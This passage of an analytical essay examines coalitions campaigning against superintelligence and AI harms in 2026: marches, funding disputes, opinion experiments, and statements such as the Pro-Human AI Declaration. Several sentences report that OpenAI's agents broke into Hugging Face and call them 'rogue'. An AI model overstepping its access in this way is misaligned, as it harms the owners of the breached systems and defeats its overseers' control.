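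Recruitment figures fit this. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a news report from the autumn, says that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several hundred volunteers are a tiny and unusual part of the public, and sign-ups are easier to get than lasting commitment. Still, if concern about extinction can now attract volunteers without help from other causes, campaigners against superintelligence have less reason to rely on those causes' supporters than they had in March.

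The same news also brought recruits to Pull the Plug, a group that had started out focused on current harms. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risks. She had never taken direct action before. She filmed while other members of the group, by then about 300 strong, unfurled a banner at a London industry dinner and shouted slogans against Nvidia and Palantir. Recruits like Emma make it harder to sort protesters into people who fear extinction and people who fear what companies are doing now.

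### The London march

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had already tried working together, on a march on Saturday 28 February 2026. Lurken had founded Pull the Plug only a few months earlier with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and they intended it from the start to be a popular movement. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise also took part in the march. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported it.

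Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, kept the two main groups' names and demands separate so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on future AI. Each group had its own sign-up page. PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle. This was close to the conditional promise Stop the AI Race sought three weeks later, except that independent auditors would also have to check that companies and countries were honouring a treaty. PauseAI already counted Demis Hassabis as a success and expected the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to need only "a bit more pressure".

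Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026) called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts before deciding how the country should use AI. The page discussed the loss of creativity, security and connection, and didn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

A person could support both a pause and binding citizens' assemblies, but the two demands might conflict in practice, because an assembly could hear the experts and vote against a pause. The separation also became less clear once the groups addressed the government together. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised a statement in which the coalition called for AI that was safe and under democratic control. It listed binding citizens' assemblies alongside stronger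 safeguards and a global pause on frontier research. An official could reasonably have read these as a single list of demands.

At the march, which began near King's Cross, PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons, compared AI with the early nuclear age and argued that states could choose to cooperate. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI and spoke mainly about corporate power. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

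The flag about AI as a thief belonged to three picturebook authors and illustrators. The one who made it told Transformer that AI was scraping the work of people like her, "regurgitating it and replacing us". Her friend worried that people might one day no longer have to make work at all. A musician named Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. Others complained that people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as memes. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but still gave extinction as his main concern.

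Some of these people wanted restrictions on scraping or everyday AI use, none of which the organisers had asked for. Real Media reported that dozens of people afterwards took part in a model assembly that Assemble ran in a church hall in Bloomsbury, where they worked on a strategy for Pull the Plug to promote.

Transformer's figure of 300 was for peak attendance, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described "thousands", far more than either organiser claimed. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. Concern about AI had grown since then, and several groups were sharing the work, so the joint format can't explain the whole increase.

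Not all 300 marchers came for a pause. PauseAI UK thought that it and Pull the Plug had about equal numbers of supporters there, while one marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Those guesses imply that 75 to 150 people came mainly for the pause, though many supported both groups. Even 75 would have been a good turnout by PauseAI's earlier standards, and the demand for a pause reached a larger audience than those people could have gathered alone.

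### Complaints from both sides

Phil Hazelden, the marcher who was "pretty bullish" about AI except that he expected superintelligence to kill everyone, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". Understanding AI quotes his complaint that the event felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He couldn't see why one speaker had attacked monopolies, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had one, and he didn't object to powering data centres with nuclear energy. He joined in when people chanted that they didn't want to die, but not when they chanted "Stop the slop".

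Hazelden thought groups that disagreed should cooperate where their interests overlapped, but he didn't feel that the other side was cooperating with him. At the assembly, three people at his table were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Yet in the closing summary, extinction was just the first item in a long list. He didn't blame PauseAI, and he liked Fournes's speech. He said he might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one it organised with a group he disliked.

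sayyesdono, who had the opposite complaint about the same march, thought talk of doom was often nonsensical and had little to do with the ways people actually encounter AI. sayyesdono wanted the speakers to explain that "AI" is a marketing term for many different technologies, and thought it futile to ask technology companies to embrace regulation. Despite all this, sayyesdono saw potential in the mixed crowd and didn't think the figureheads necessarily spoke for it.

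Separate demands didn't prevent either complaint, because marchers hear the same speeches and appear to support all of them. A photograph of the crowd doesn't show who stayed silent during a chant. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing speakers together and agreeing on chants. After the march, members of PauseAI UK argued at length about whether to keep using the word "techbro". But a speech that pleased both Hazelden and sayyesdono would have to avoid saying whether superintelligence was coming, which is the central issue for PauseAI.

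The two unhappy marchers show that the joint format can lose supporters on both sides, including someone who already agreed with PauseAI about extinction, but they are too few to show whether it gained more people than it lost. PauseAI also reached illustrators and climate campaigners who might never have come to a march about superintelligence alone. How much that helps the campaign against superintelligence depends largely on what those people ask for later.

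### Whether allies take up the frontier demand

Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, is the clearest example of an ally moving towards the frontier demand. In June 2026 it organised a letter to Congress from more than 500 organisations, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that they asked for a national moratorium on new data centres until there were adequate regulations. Their main reasons were energy, water, pollution and electricity prices, though they also mentioned lost jobs and social instability.

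Five months later, the group turned to the technology inside the buildings. In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) wrote for Food & Water Watch that American companies "like Anthropic" posed huge threats to the economy, democracy and the planet, and that political leaders must take charge. People who favour joint campaigning hope for this kind of shift. A group that began by campaigning about water and power lines had called for a brake on advanced AI, and it brought experience of local organising that PauseAI can't match.

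But Food & Water Watch reached this position for its own reasons. It can support slowing AI because of the threat to the economy, democracy and the planet without believing in superintelligence, so it might accept a settlement that a MIRI researcher would consider useless. If companies paid for clean power and Congress passed strong labour laws, some environmental allies might feel they had won. Understanding AI raises a similar doubt about local campaigners, who may lose interest in AI once they have stopped the data centre in their neighbourhood.

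It is also hard to tell what changed the group's position, and there is no sign that a joint march persuaded it. Between June and November, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Food & Water Watch was already a key backer of Sanders's earlier bill to halt data-centre construction, so it may have followed his lead, or it may simply have responded to the news.

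Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the US Senate in Michigan, shifted in a similar way. In July his campaign proposed a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. After Coxon's warning, he said this plan did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams. The timing again suggests that events influenced him more than coalition-building did. Campaigners may still have helped by having a stronger demand ready when he wanted one.

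Allies also keep their other commitments, and people who share a demand can still put each other off through habits and symbols that aren't part of it. On 30 November, DiFelice (2026), in *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You*, announced that the group would not use generative AI in its own content, and presented this promise alongside its campaign for a data-centre moratorium. Nobody else has to make the same promise, but Zack M. Davis, who took an AI-assisted placard to a protest against superintelligence, might get a cool reception at a Food & Water Watch rally.

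### Rival candidates

Elections strain a coalition more than marches do, because supporters have to back a whole candidate. In the 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the sitting congresswoman, Valerie Foushee. AI safety money supported Foushee through a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent advocate of AI safety. (Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates.) Foushee narrowly won in March.

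Understanding AI describes a similar division in San Francisco. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the California AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. He faced Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the congresswoman who had introduced the data-centre bill with Sanders. Few American politicians had closer links to the fight against AI risk than Wiener, but a left-wing voter who wanted to restrain the AI companies could easily have preferred Chakrabarti on other grounds.

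Money can make such differences worse. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates in both parties who favour regulating AI. A campaigner focused on AI risk may welcome any money that helps to defeat opponents of regulation, but Food & Water Watch, which lists Anthropic among the companies it says threaten democracy, has good reason to distrust Anthropic's money.

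These races don't rule out cooperation on a bill or a march. Two primaries are a small sample, and endorsements depend on a candidate's record, chances of winning and policies unrelated to AI. At the San Francisco march in March 2026, the same month as Foushee's victory, Trazzi and others said excitedly that "we have Bernie on our side". They could count on Sanders to oppose the AI race while people who shared their fears spent money against his candidate.

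## The objection that separation leaves present harms unaddressed

If the campaign for a superintelligence ban keeps to one demand, illustrators, office workers and victims of deepfakes have to look elsewhere for help. Critics have objected to this since 2023, usually by calling talk of extinction a distraction. They may have any of three complaints in mind:

- Attention: people who hear about extinction may worry less about those whom AI has already hurt.
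- Resources: money, expert staff and legislators' time may go to whichever cause has the richer backers.
- Power: whoever decides which issue is "survival" and which issues are "other" ranks people's interests without asking them.

Each complaint could be right even if the others are wrong. For example, foundations might stop paying for illustrators' lawyers even if the public remained as worried about illustrators as before.

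### Who makes the objection

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell raised both complaints, about attention and about power, in March 2023, within days of the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it dealt with none of the harms already under way, including data theft, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They thought it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imaginary utopia or apocalypse. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, among them artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering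 what AI systems produce. Mitchell added that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes all three complaints. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus. They think the subject gets too much attention and money. Their examples include $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This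 shows that AI safety donors had access, but not that Heinrich neglected anything because of it.

The think tank Brookings made the complaint about resources most directly. Its *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because resources were shrinking and dangerous AI was a long way off. The forecast about dangerous AI has held up poorly. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By May 2026, according to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, many employees of the leading companies expected AI to take over that research completely within a year or two. Anyone who ranks problems by urgency, as Brookings did, should now spend a larger share of their time on loss of control.

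Unions and artists' groups have mostly pressed their own concerns in 2026 without accusing anyone of distracting the public. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions with nearly 15 million members, came close to doing so in April when she told the National Press Club that AI "is a right now issue". Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that she wanted immediate legislation on safety at work, privacy and job security, all of which someone campaigning for a ban on superintelligence could also support.

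### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics who call extinction a distraction are making a causal claim, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out in steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

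Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the causal steps. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but it is reasonable to ask critics for evidence of cause and effect.

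The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For the three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

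In the first experiment, participants then rated only whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In the last experiment, they asked all three questions.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen too. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results were bound to look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and researchers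 usually count a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
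| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first result, a rise, meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only result that favours the distraction argument. It was the largest of the seven changes and missed the threshold very narrowly. But the third experiment was larger, used the same question and found no fall, so the 0.42 fall was probably due to chance.

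In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The experiments are fairly good evidence against the complaint about attention, at least for a single exposure, but five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, because a high score for extinction didn't limit the score they could give job losses.

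A foundation or a Senate committee has to choose among concerns. A grant officer may worry about illustrators as much as ever and still have only one grant to award, so the experiments can't settle the complaint about resources. They don't settle the complaint about power either, because people can keep all their concerns and still have no say in which ones a campaign puts first.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan no longer accepts the distraction argument for either public opinion or policy. In remarks quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he said he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he had seen many cases of the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions benefiting from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because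 he once supported the argument, but it is one observer's impression. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

### Money, experts and legislative time

Warnings of extinction first received heavy coverage in 2023, but grants, policies and web searches from that year show little sign that present harms lost funding or attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years. Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is a better example for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers replied that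 existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. Copyright was a possible exception, because in a simple statistical model a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright. But searches about copyright still rose overall, and the model left out many things that could have affected both kinds of search. Nobody seems to have repeated this combined check of grants, policies and searches with later data.

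Newer figures do show a large gap in money. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the main donors to AI safety together gave a little over half a billion dollars in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. The estimates are rough and count some money twice. They also cover all kinds of AI safety work, so they don't show how much reaches campaigns for a ban.

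The largest recent pledge for work on present harms is much smaller. In *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the MacArthur Foundation announced that ten foundations would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. DAIR and the AI Now Institute each received $500,000 from Humanity AI's first large round of grants, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The whole round was about half the $36.6 million that Coefficient gave a single AI safety group, Redwood Research, a figure reported in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

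The complaint holds only if some of the AI safety money would otherwise go to artists or workers. That seems unlikely, because the donors are mostly different people. Coefficient Giving's money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also fund a great deal of global health work. If they stopped funding AI safety, malaria charities would probably benefit more than illustrators. Digital rights groups did lose a lot of money in 2025, but that was because the US government cut its grants, as Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump* reports. AI safety donors consider their own field poorly funded compared with climate work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy.

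Competition for experts is more plausible than competition for money. Coefficient's AI teams wrote in May that they had far more money than people able to assess grants. Groups working on present harms are short of experts too. European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* says that too few European organisations have the skills to examine and challenge AI systems. The fund's grants are also small. Its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* describes funding that has to last two years, or about €64,000 per organisation per year. An AI safety group with Redwood's budget could easily outbid these organisations for an engineer. How often that happens is unknown.

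Legislators' time is scarce as well, but warnings about superintelligence have not taken up much of it in Congress. In *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), unions and their allies complained that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive AI legislation, nearly two years after its working group published a plan. They blamed the Trump administration and the AI industry, which had spent heavily on lobbying against state laws, rather than people who worry about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter had annoyed Gebru and Mitchell three years earlier, signed the unions' letter after it was delivered. It thereby supported protections for workers without making them a condition of supporting a superintelligence ban.

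### Who decides what comes first

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people on both sides of the AI art dispute share an interest in survival. Loi and colleagues distrust such arguments and write of an "illusion of neutrality". A campaign against extinction appears to take no side because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but campaigners who put it first have already decided that it matters more than dignity or justice, which are harder to quantify.

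Loi and colleagues blame much of this on longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate today's decisions, and on longtermists' habit of multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives. If extinction would prevent a trillion future people from existing, a 1 percent chance of it counts as 10 billion lost lives, more than the number of people now alive. No harm to today's workers can outweigh that number, even if the 1 percent estimate is shaky.

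The criticism is much stronger against longtermism than against a superintelligence ban. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome and that it would kill people alive today, so its case doesn't depend on a trillion future people. Even a 10 percent chance, the low end of the range Stuart Russell attributes to most experts, would mean an expected loss of more than 800 million living people. Loi and colleagues point out that the probability is open to dispute.

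These critics also complain that this kind of thinking treats superintelligence as inevitable and suits AI companies by focusing on risks that don't threaten their profits. This may be true of some company-funded safety research, but campaigners for a ban think superintelligence is avoidable and want to outlaw the companies' most ambitious project.

The question of consent is harder to answer. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much to give up to make it less likely. A treaty that limits chips and research would affect people in countries that had little part in writing it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related argument on behalf of the global South. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but objects when wealthy parties in the North present them as the most important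 risks and forget whose livelihoods are at stake.

Campaigners can reply that nobody holds a vote before choosing a cause. An actors' union, for example, doesn't consult taxi drivers about what to demand from the studios. That is a fair defence for a group that speaks only for its members, but someone who demands a worldwide ban in the name of humanity also speaks for people outside the group. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies would give at least some of those people a say.

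### Groups that can campaign for themselves

Supporters of separation reply that a campaign with one demand doesn't stop anyone else from running another. But that is little help to groups without the means to campaign.

The Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers in 2023, and later reached an agreement over the use of actors' likenesses in the video app Sora, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. In May 2026 it secured stricter limits on AI in a tentative agreement with the studios, this time without a strike, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. The union's executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, calls collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI in Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On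 AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026).

American journalists have also made progress this way. Their union, the NewsGuild, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit rules on AI. When Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, its reporters forced the company into arbitration, and managers dismantled the tools. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) quotes the union's president, Jon Schleuss: "Without a contract and without a union, you have no say."

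The Human Artistry Campaign relies on famous supporters and the record industry's lobbyists. Hogg and Garcia report that nearly 1,000 artists signed its New York Times advertisement. Complete Music Update (2026) notes that some AI companies now sign licensing deals with rights-holders, including music companies, although many still use work without permission. A freelance illustrator may get little from those deals, but the coalition can plainly get attention without MIRI's help.

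The White House's plan for federal AI law meets some groups' demands but not others'. The plan asks Congress to stop people from distributing or selling AI replicas of someone's voice or likeness without permission, but leaves out protections against discrimination and unsafe work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Actors and musicians have wanted limits on replicas for years. The AFL-CIO wants the omitted protections and has millions of members, so even a large organisation can't count on getting its way.

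Data labellers in Kenya have far fewer resources. They prepare training examples for AI systems and check the systems' output, which can mean looking at horrific material for hours at a time. Many earn only a few dollars a day, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say about the work, as 404 Media reports. Ten of them formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted to start a trade union but found it difficult in Kenya, so they founded the Data Labelers Association instead in early 2025. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, the association gained 800 members within a few months, most of whom keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals. Its president, Joan Kinyua, argued in an interview with the AI Now Institute that the usual talk of "human capital" in AI makes such workers invisible.

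Freedom to run a separate campaign is of little use to these workers. They can't bargain as SAG-AFTRA does, and members who are afraid to admit they belong to the association are unlikely to appear in a newspaper advertisement.

Data labellers might not do much better inside a broad campaign against AI. Its organisers would have good reason to add the demands of allies who can turn out protesters or lobby Congress, and most supporters in San Francisco or London have probably never heard of the Data Labelers Association. Weak groups can lose out within a coalition, as Black women did in the American suffrage movement. A foundation could help the association get the lawyers, money and protection from reprisals it needs without asking ban campaigners to change their demand.

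A superintelligence ban might also cost data labellers some of their income, since part of their work comes from training new models. Some might accept the loss if they thought the danger was real, and others might want compensation first. A campaign that leaves their pay and conditions to other groups could at least ask them about the ban.

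## Whether adding issues gains or loses supporters

### An invented electorate

Campaigners who take up other groups' demands usually hope to gain supporters. To see when this works, suppose that 60 percent of voters back a superintelligence ban and 50 percent back strict limits on AI art. These figures are invented for illustration.

If people's views on the two issues are unrelated, half of the ban's supporters also want limits on AI art, so 30 percent of all voters want both. A package that requires both would keep those voters and lose the 30 percent who want only the ban. Another 20 percent want only the limits. A single demand could reach 80 percent if either concern were enough to make someone support it.

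But voters who hold one view may be more likely to hold the other. If 45 percent of voters hold both, the package keeps 45 percent, and the single demand can reach at most 65 percent. The table also shows the smallest and largest possible overlaps between groups of 60 and 50 percent, which are 10 and 50 percent of voters.

| Back both (all that a package keeps) | Back only the ban | Back only limits on art | Back at least one |
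|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| 45% | 15% | 5% | 65% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 60% |

The package does worse than the ban alone in every row, even when everyone who wants limits on art also wants the ban. When the two groups overlap more, the package loses fewer supporters, but there are also fewer new people to recruit.

The last column assumes that everyone worried about art would support the campaign. The 80 percent includes 20 percent who are worried about art but do not back a ban, and they would have to change their minds to support a campaign that asks only for a ban. If half of them did, the campaign would have 70 percent. If none did, it would have at most the 60 percent it started with, because talk about art might put off some ban supporters who like image generators. A campaign that won over half of the 20 percent would break even if it lost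 a third of the 30 percent who want only the ban. With a 45 percent overlap, winning over half of the newcomers would add 2.5 percent of voters, and losing a sixth of those who want only the ban would cancel the gain.

Counting supporters also gives a lukewarm supporter the same weight as someone who will march or call a senator. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters support the ban and 2 percent of those supporters, or 12 people, act on it. If a package of issues halves support to 300, the share who act must at least double, to 4 percent, for the campaign to keep 12 active supporters. That is possible, given that messages about extinction did poorly in the British and American trials, but a campaign can talk about jobs without adding a demand about them.

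How much enthusiasm helps depends on what the campaign needs. A dozen determined people can get a neglected bill onto a legislator's desk, but when the Senate votes on a treaty, a passionate senator still has only one vote.

### One demand and 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute has organised one campaign with a single demand and another with a package of demands, less than five months apart and with many of the same signers. These are the closest real campaigns to the invented example.

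The Future of Life Institute launched the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement makes a single demand, a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Above the demand, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* web page lists possible reasons for it, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Signers don't have to choose among them. The statement has collected at least 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a petition by Ekō, an online campaign group.

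The signers have very different politics. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. It also lists the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the musician will.i.am, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

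The signers agreed on a sentence, but they may not have agreed on what it meant. In the same announcement, Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it simply required adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* interprets the sentence as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and argues that signers needn't propose a particular policy. A short demand can hold a coalition together partly because it leaves such questions open. Fewer of these signers would probably support MIRI's draft treaty, which is far more specific.

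The package was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March 2026. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, its drafters wrote it at several workshops, and the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify it. It has 33 principles, although the figure given in a news agency report in Dawn was 34. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-made content that people could mistake for human work, and make companies test chatbots for effects on mental health before release. Executives could also face criminal penalties if their products caused catastrophic harm.

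None of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deals with copyright, illustrators' main complaint. The closest one gives people rights over their personal data, including data in training sets, which would not obviously cover a published drawing. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, endorsed the spirit of the Declaration but added its own statement, in which it asked for copyright protection and stronger bargaining rights. Ed Newton-Rex signed the Declaration even though it omits copyright. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for training only on work they have permission to use.

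### Who signed, and what it cost them

Bannon and SAG-AFTRA both signed the Declaration, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. It now has signatures from 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals. That counts against the claim that a coalition cannot stay together around a package of issues. If each of the Declaration's 33 principles had driven away everyone with a doubt about it, hardly any of these groups would have signed.

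However, no signer had to vote for a bill or give up a contract. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute dated to the New Orleans meeting in January. The Project Liberty Institute signed while noting that some liability provisions would need more work. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed even though that division had set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025. A coalition that can agree on principles might still split over a law, and Bannon and Sanders already disagree about China.

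Some people signed the single demand but not the package. Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the Superintelligence Statement, but neither was on the April 2026 list of signers of the Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published alongside its *New Poll* (2026). MIRI was not among the organisations on that list either, although its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had signed as an individual. Several employees of the Center for AI Safety had also signed, but the center itself had not. ControlAI and PauseAI had signed as organisations.

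MIRI's absence is consistent with its best-known figures' advice against combining issues. But the missing signatures may have other explanations. Perhaps nobody asked Hinton, or MIRI's staff thought a personal signature was enough. The lists therefore can't show how many people the other 32 principles deterred from signing.

The package also grew when campaigners took the Declaration to the public. Ekō's petition on its behalf, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), says AI is "reshaping every issue we care about" and includes complaints about slop, propaganda and higher energy and healthcare bills. The Declaration contains no principle about energy bills, so someone who agreed to its text might find their name attached to a broader campaign, much as marchers in London heard speeches that went beyond PauseAI's demand.

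### Team Human

Team Human, a newer campaign, invites people to support one demand for many reasons. Its statement says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It began on 3 October 2026 with the support of the Center for AI Safety, which will deliver the signatures to legislators. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) names Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz as the campaign's founders.

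Team Human's campaign website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says "We demand one thing" and gives many reasons for it, including scams, deepfakes, surveillance, killer robots, extinction, and artists having to compete with copies of themselves. The video makers who signed also have different reasons. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and worries about creativity and critical thinking. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation, while the channel Joseph's Machines cites the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July.

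Team Human's statement includes art among its reasons but makes no demands about it, so people can sign without opposing image generators. The Center for AI Safety also supported a songwriting contest that autumn. Sasha Allen won the $15,000 first prize for a folk song about what people lose when machines take over making art. People can like the song without opposing image generators, too.

The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. But Diario TI points out that this total doesn't count unique people, and that subscribing to a channel doesn't mean endorsing what it endorses. The creators were not paid for signing, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos on AI safety.

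Team Human avoids the package's main drawback, but it has not shown that the 80 percent in the invented example is achievable. It asks for a slowdown, which is easier to accept than a ban, so its supporters include people who might refuse to go further. Its website links to the Superintelligence Statement and proposes tracking specialised chips, but the text people sign mentions neither, so an environmentalist who signed in the hope of fewer data centres has not agreed to a ban on superintelligence.

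### What polls say about a ban

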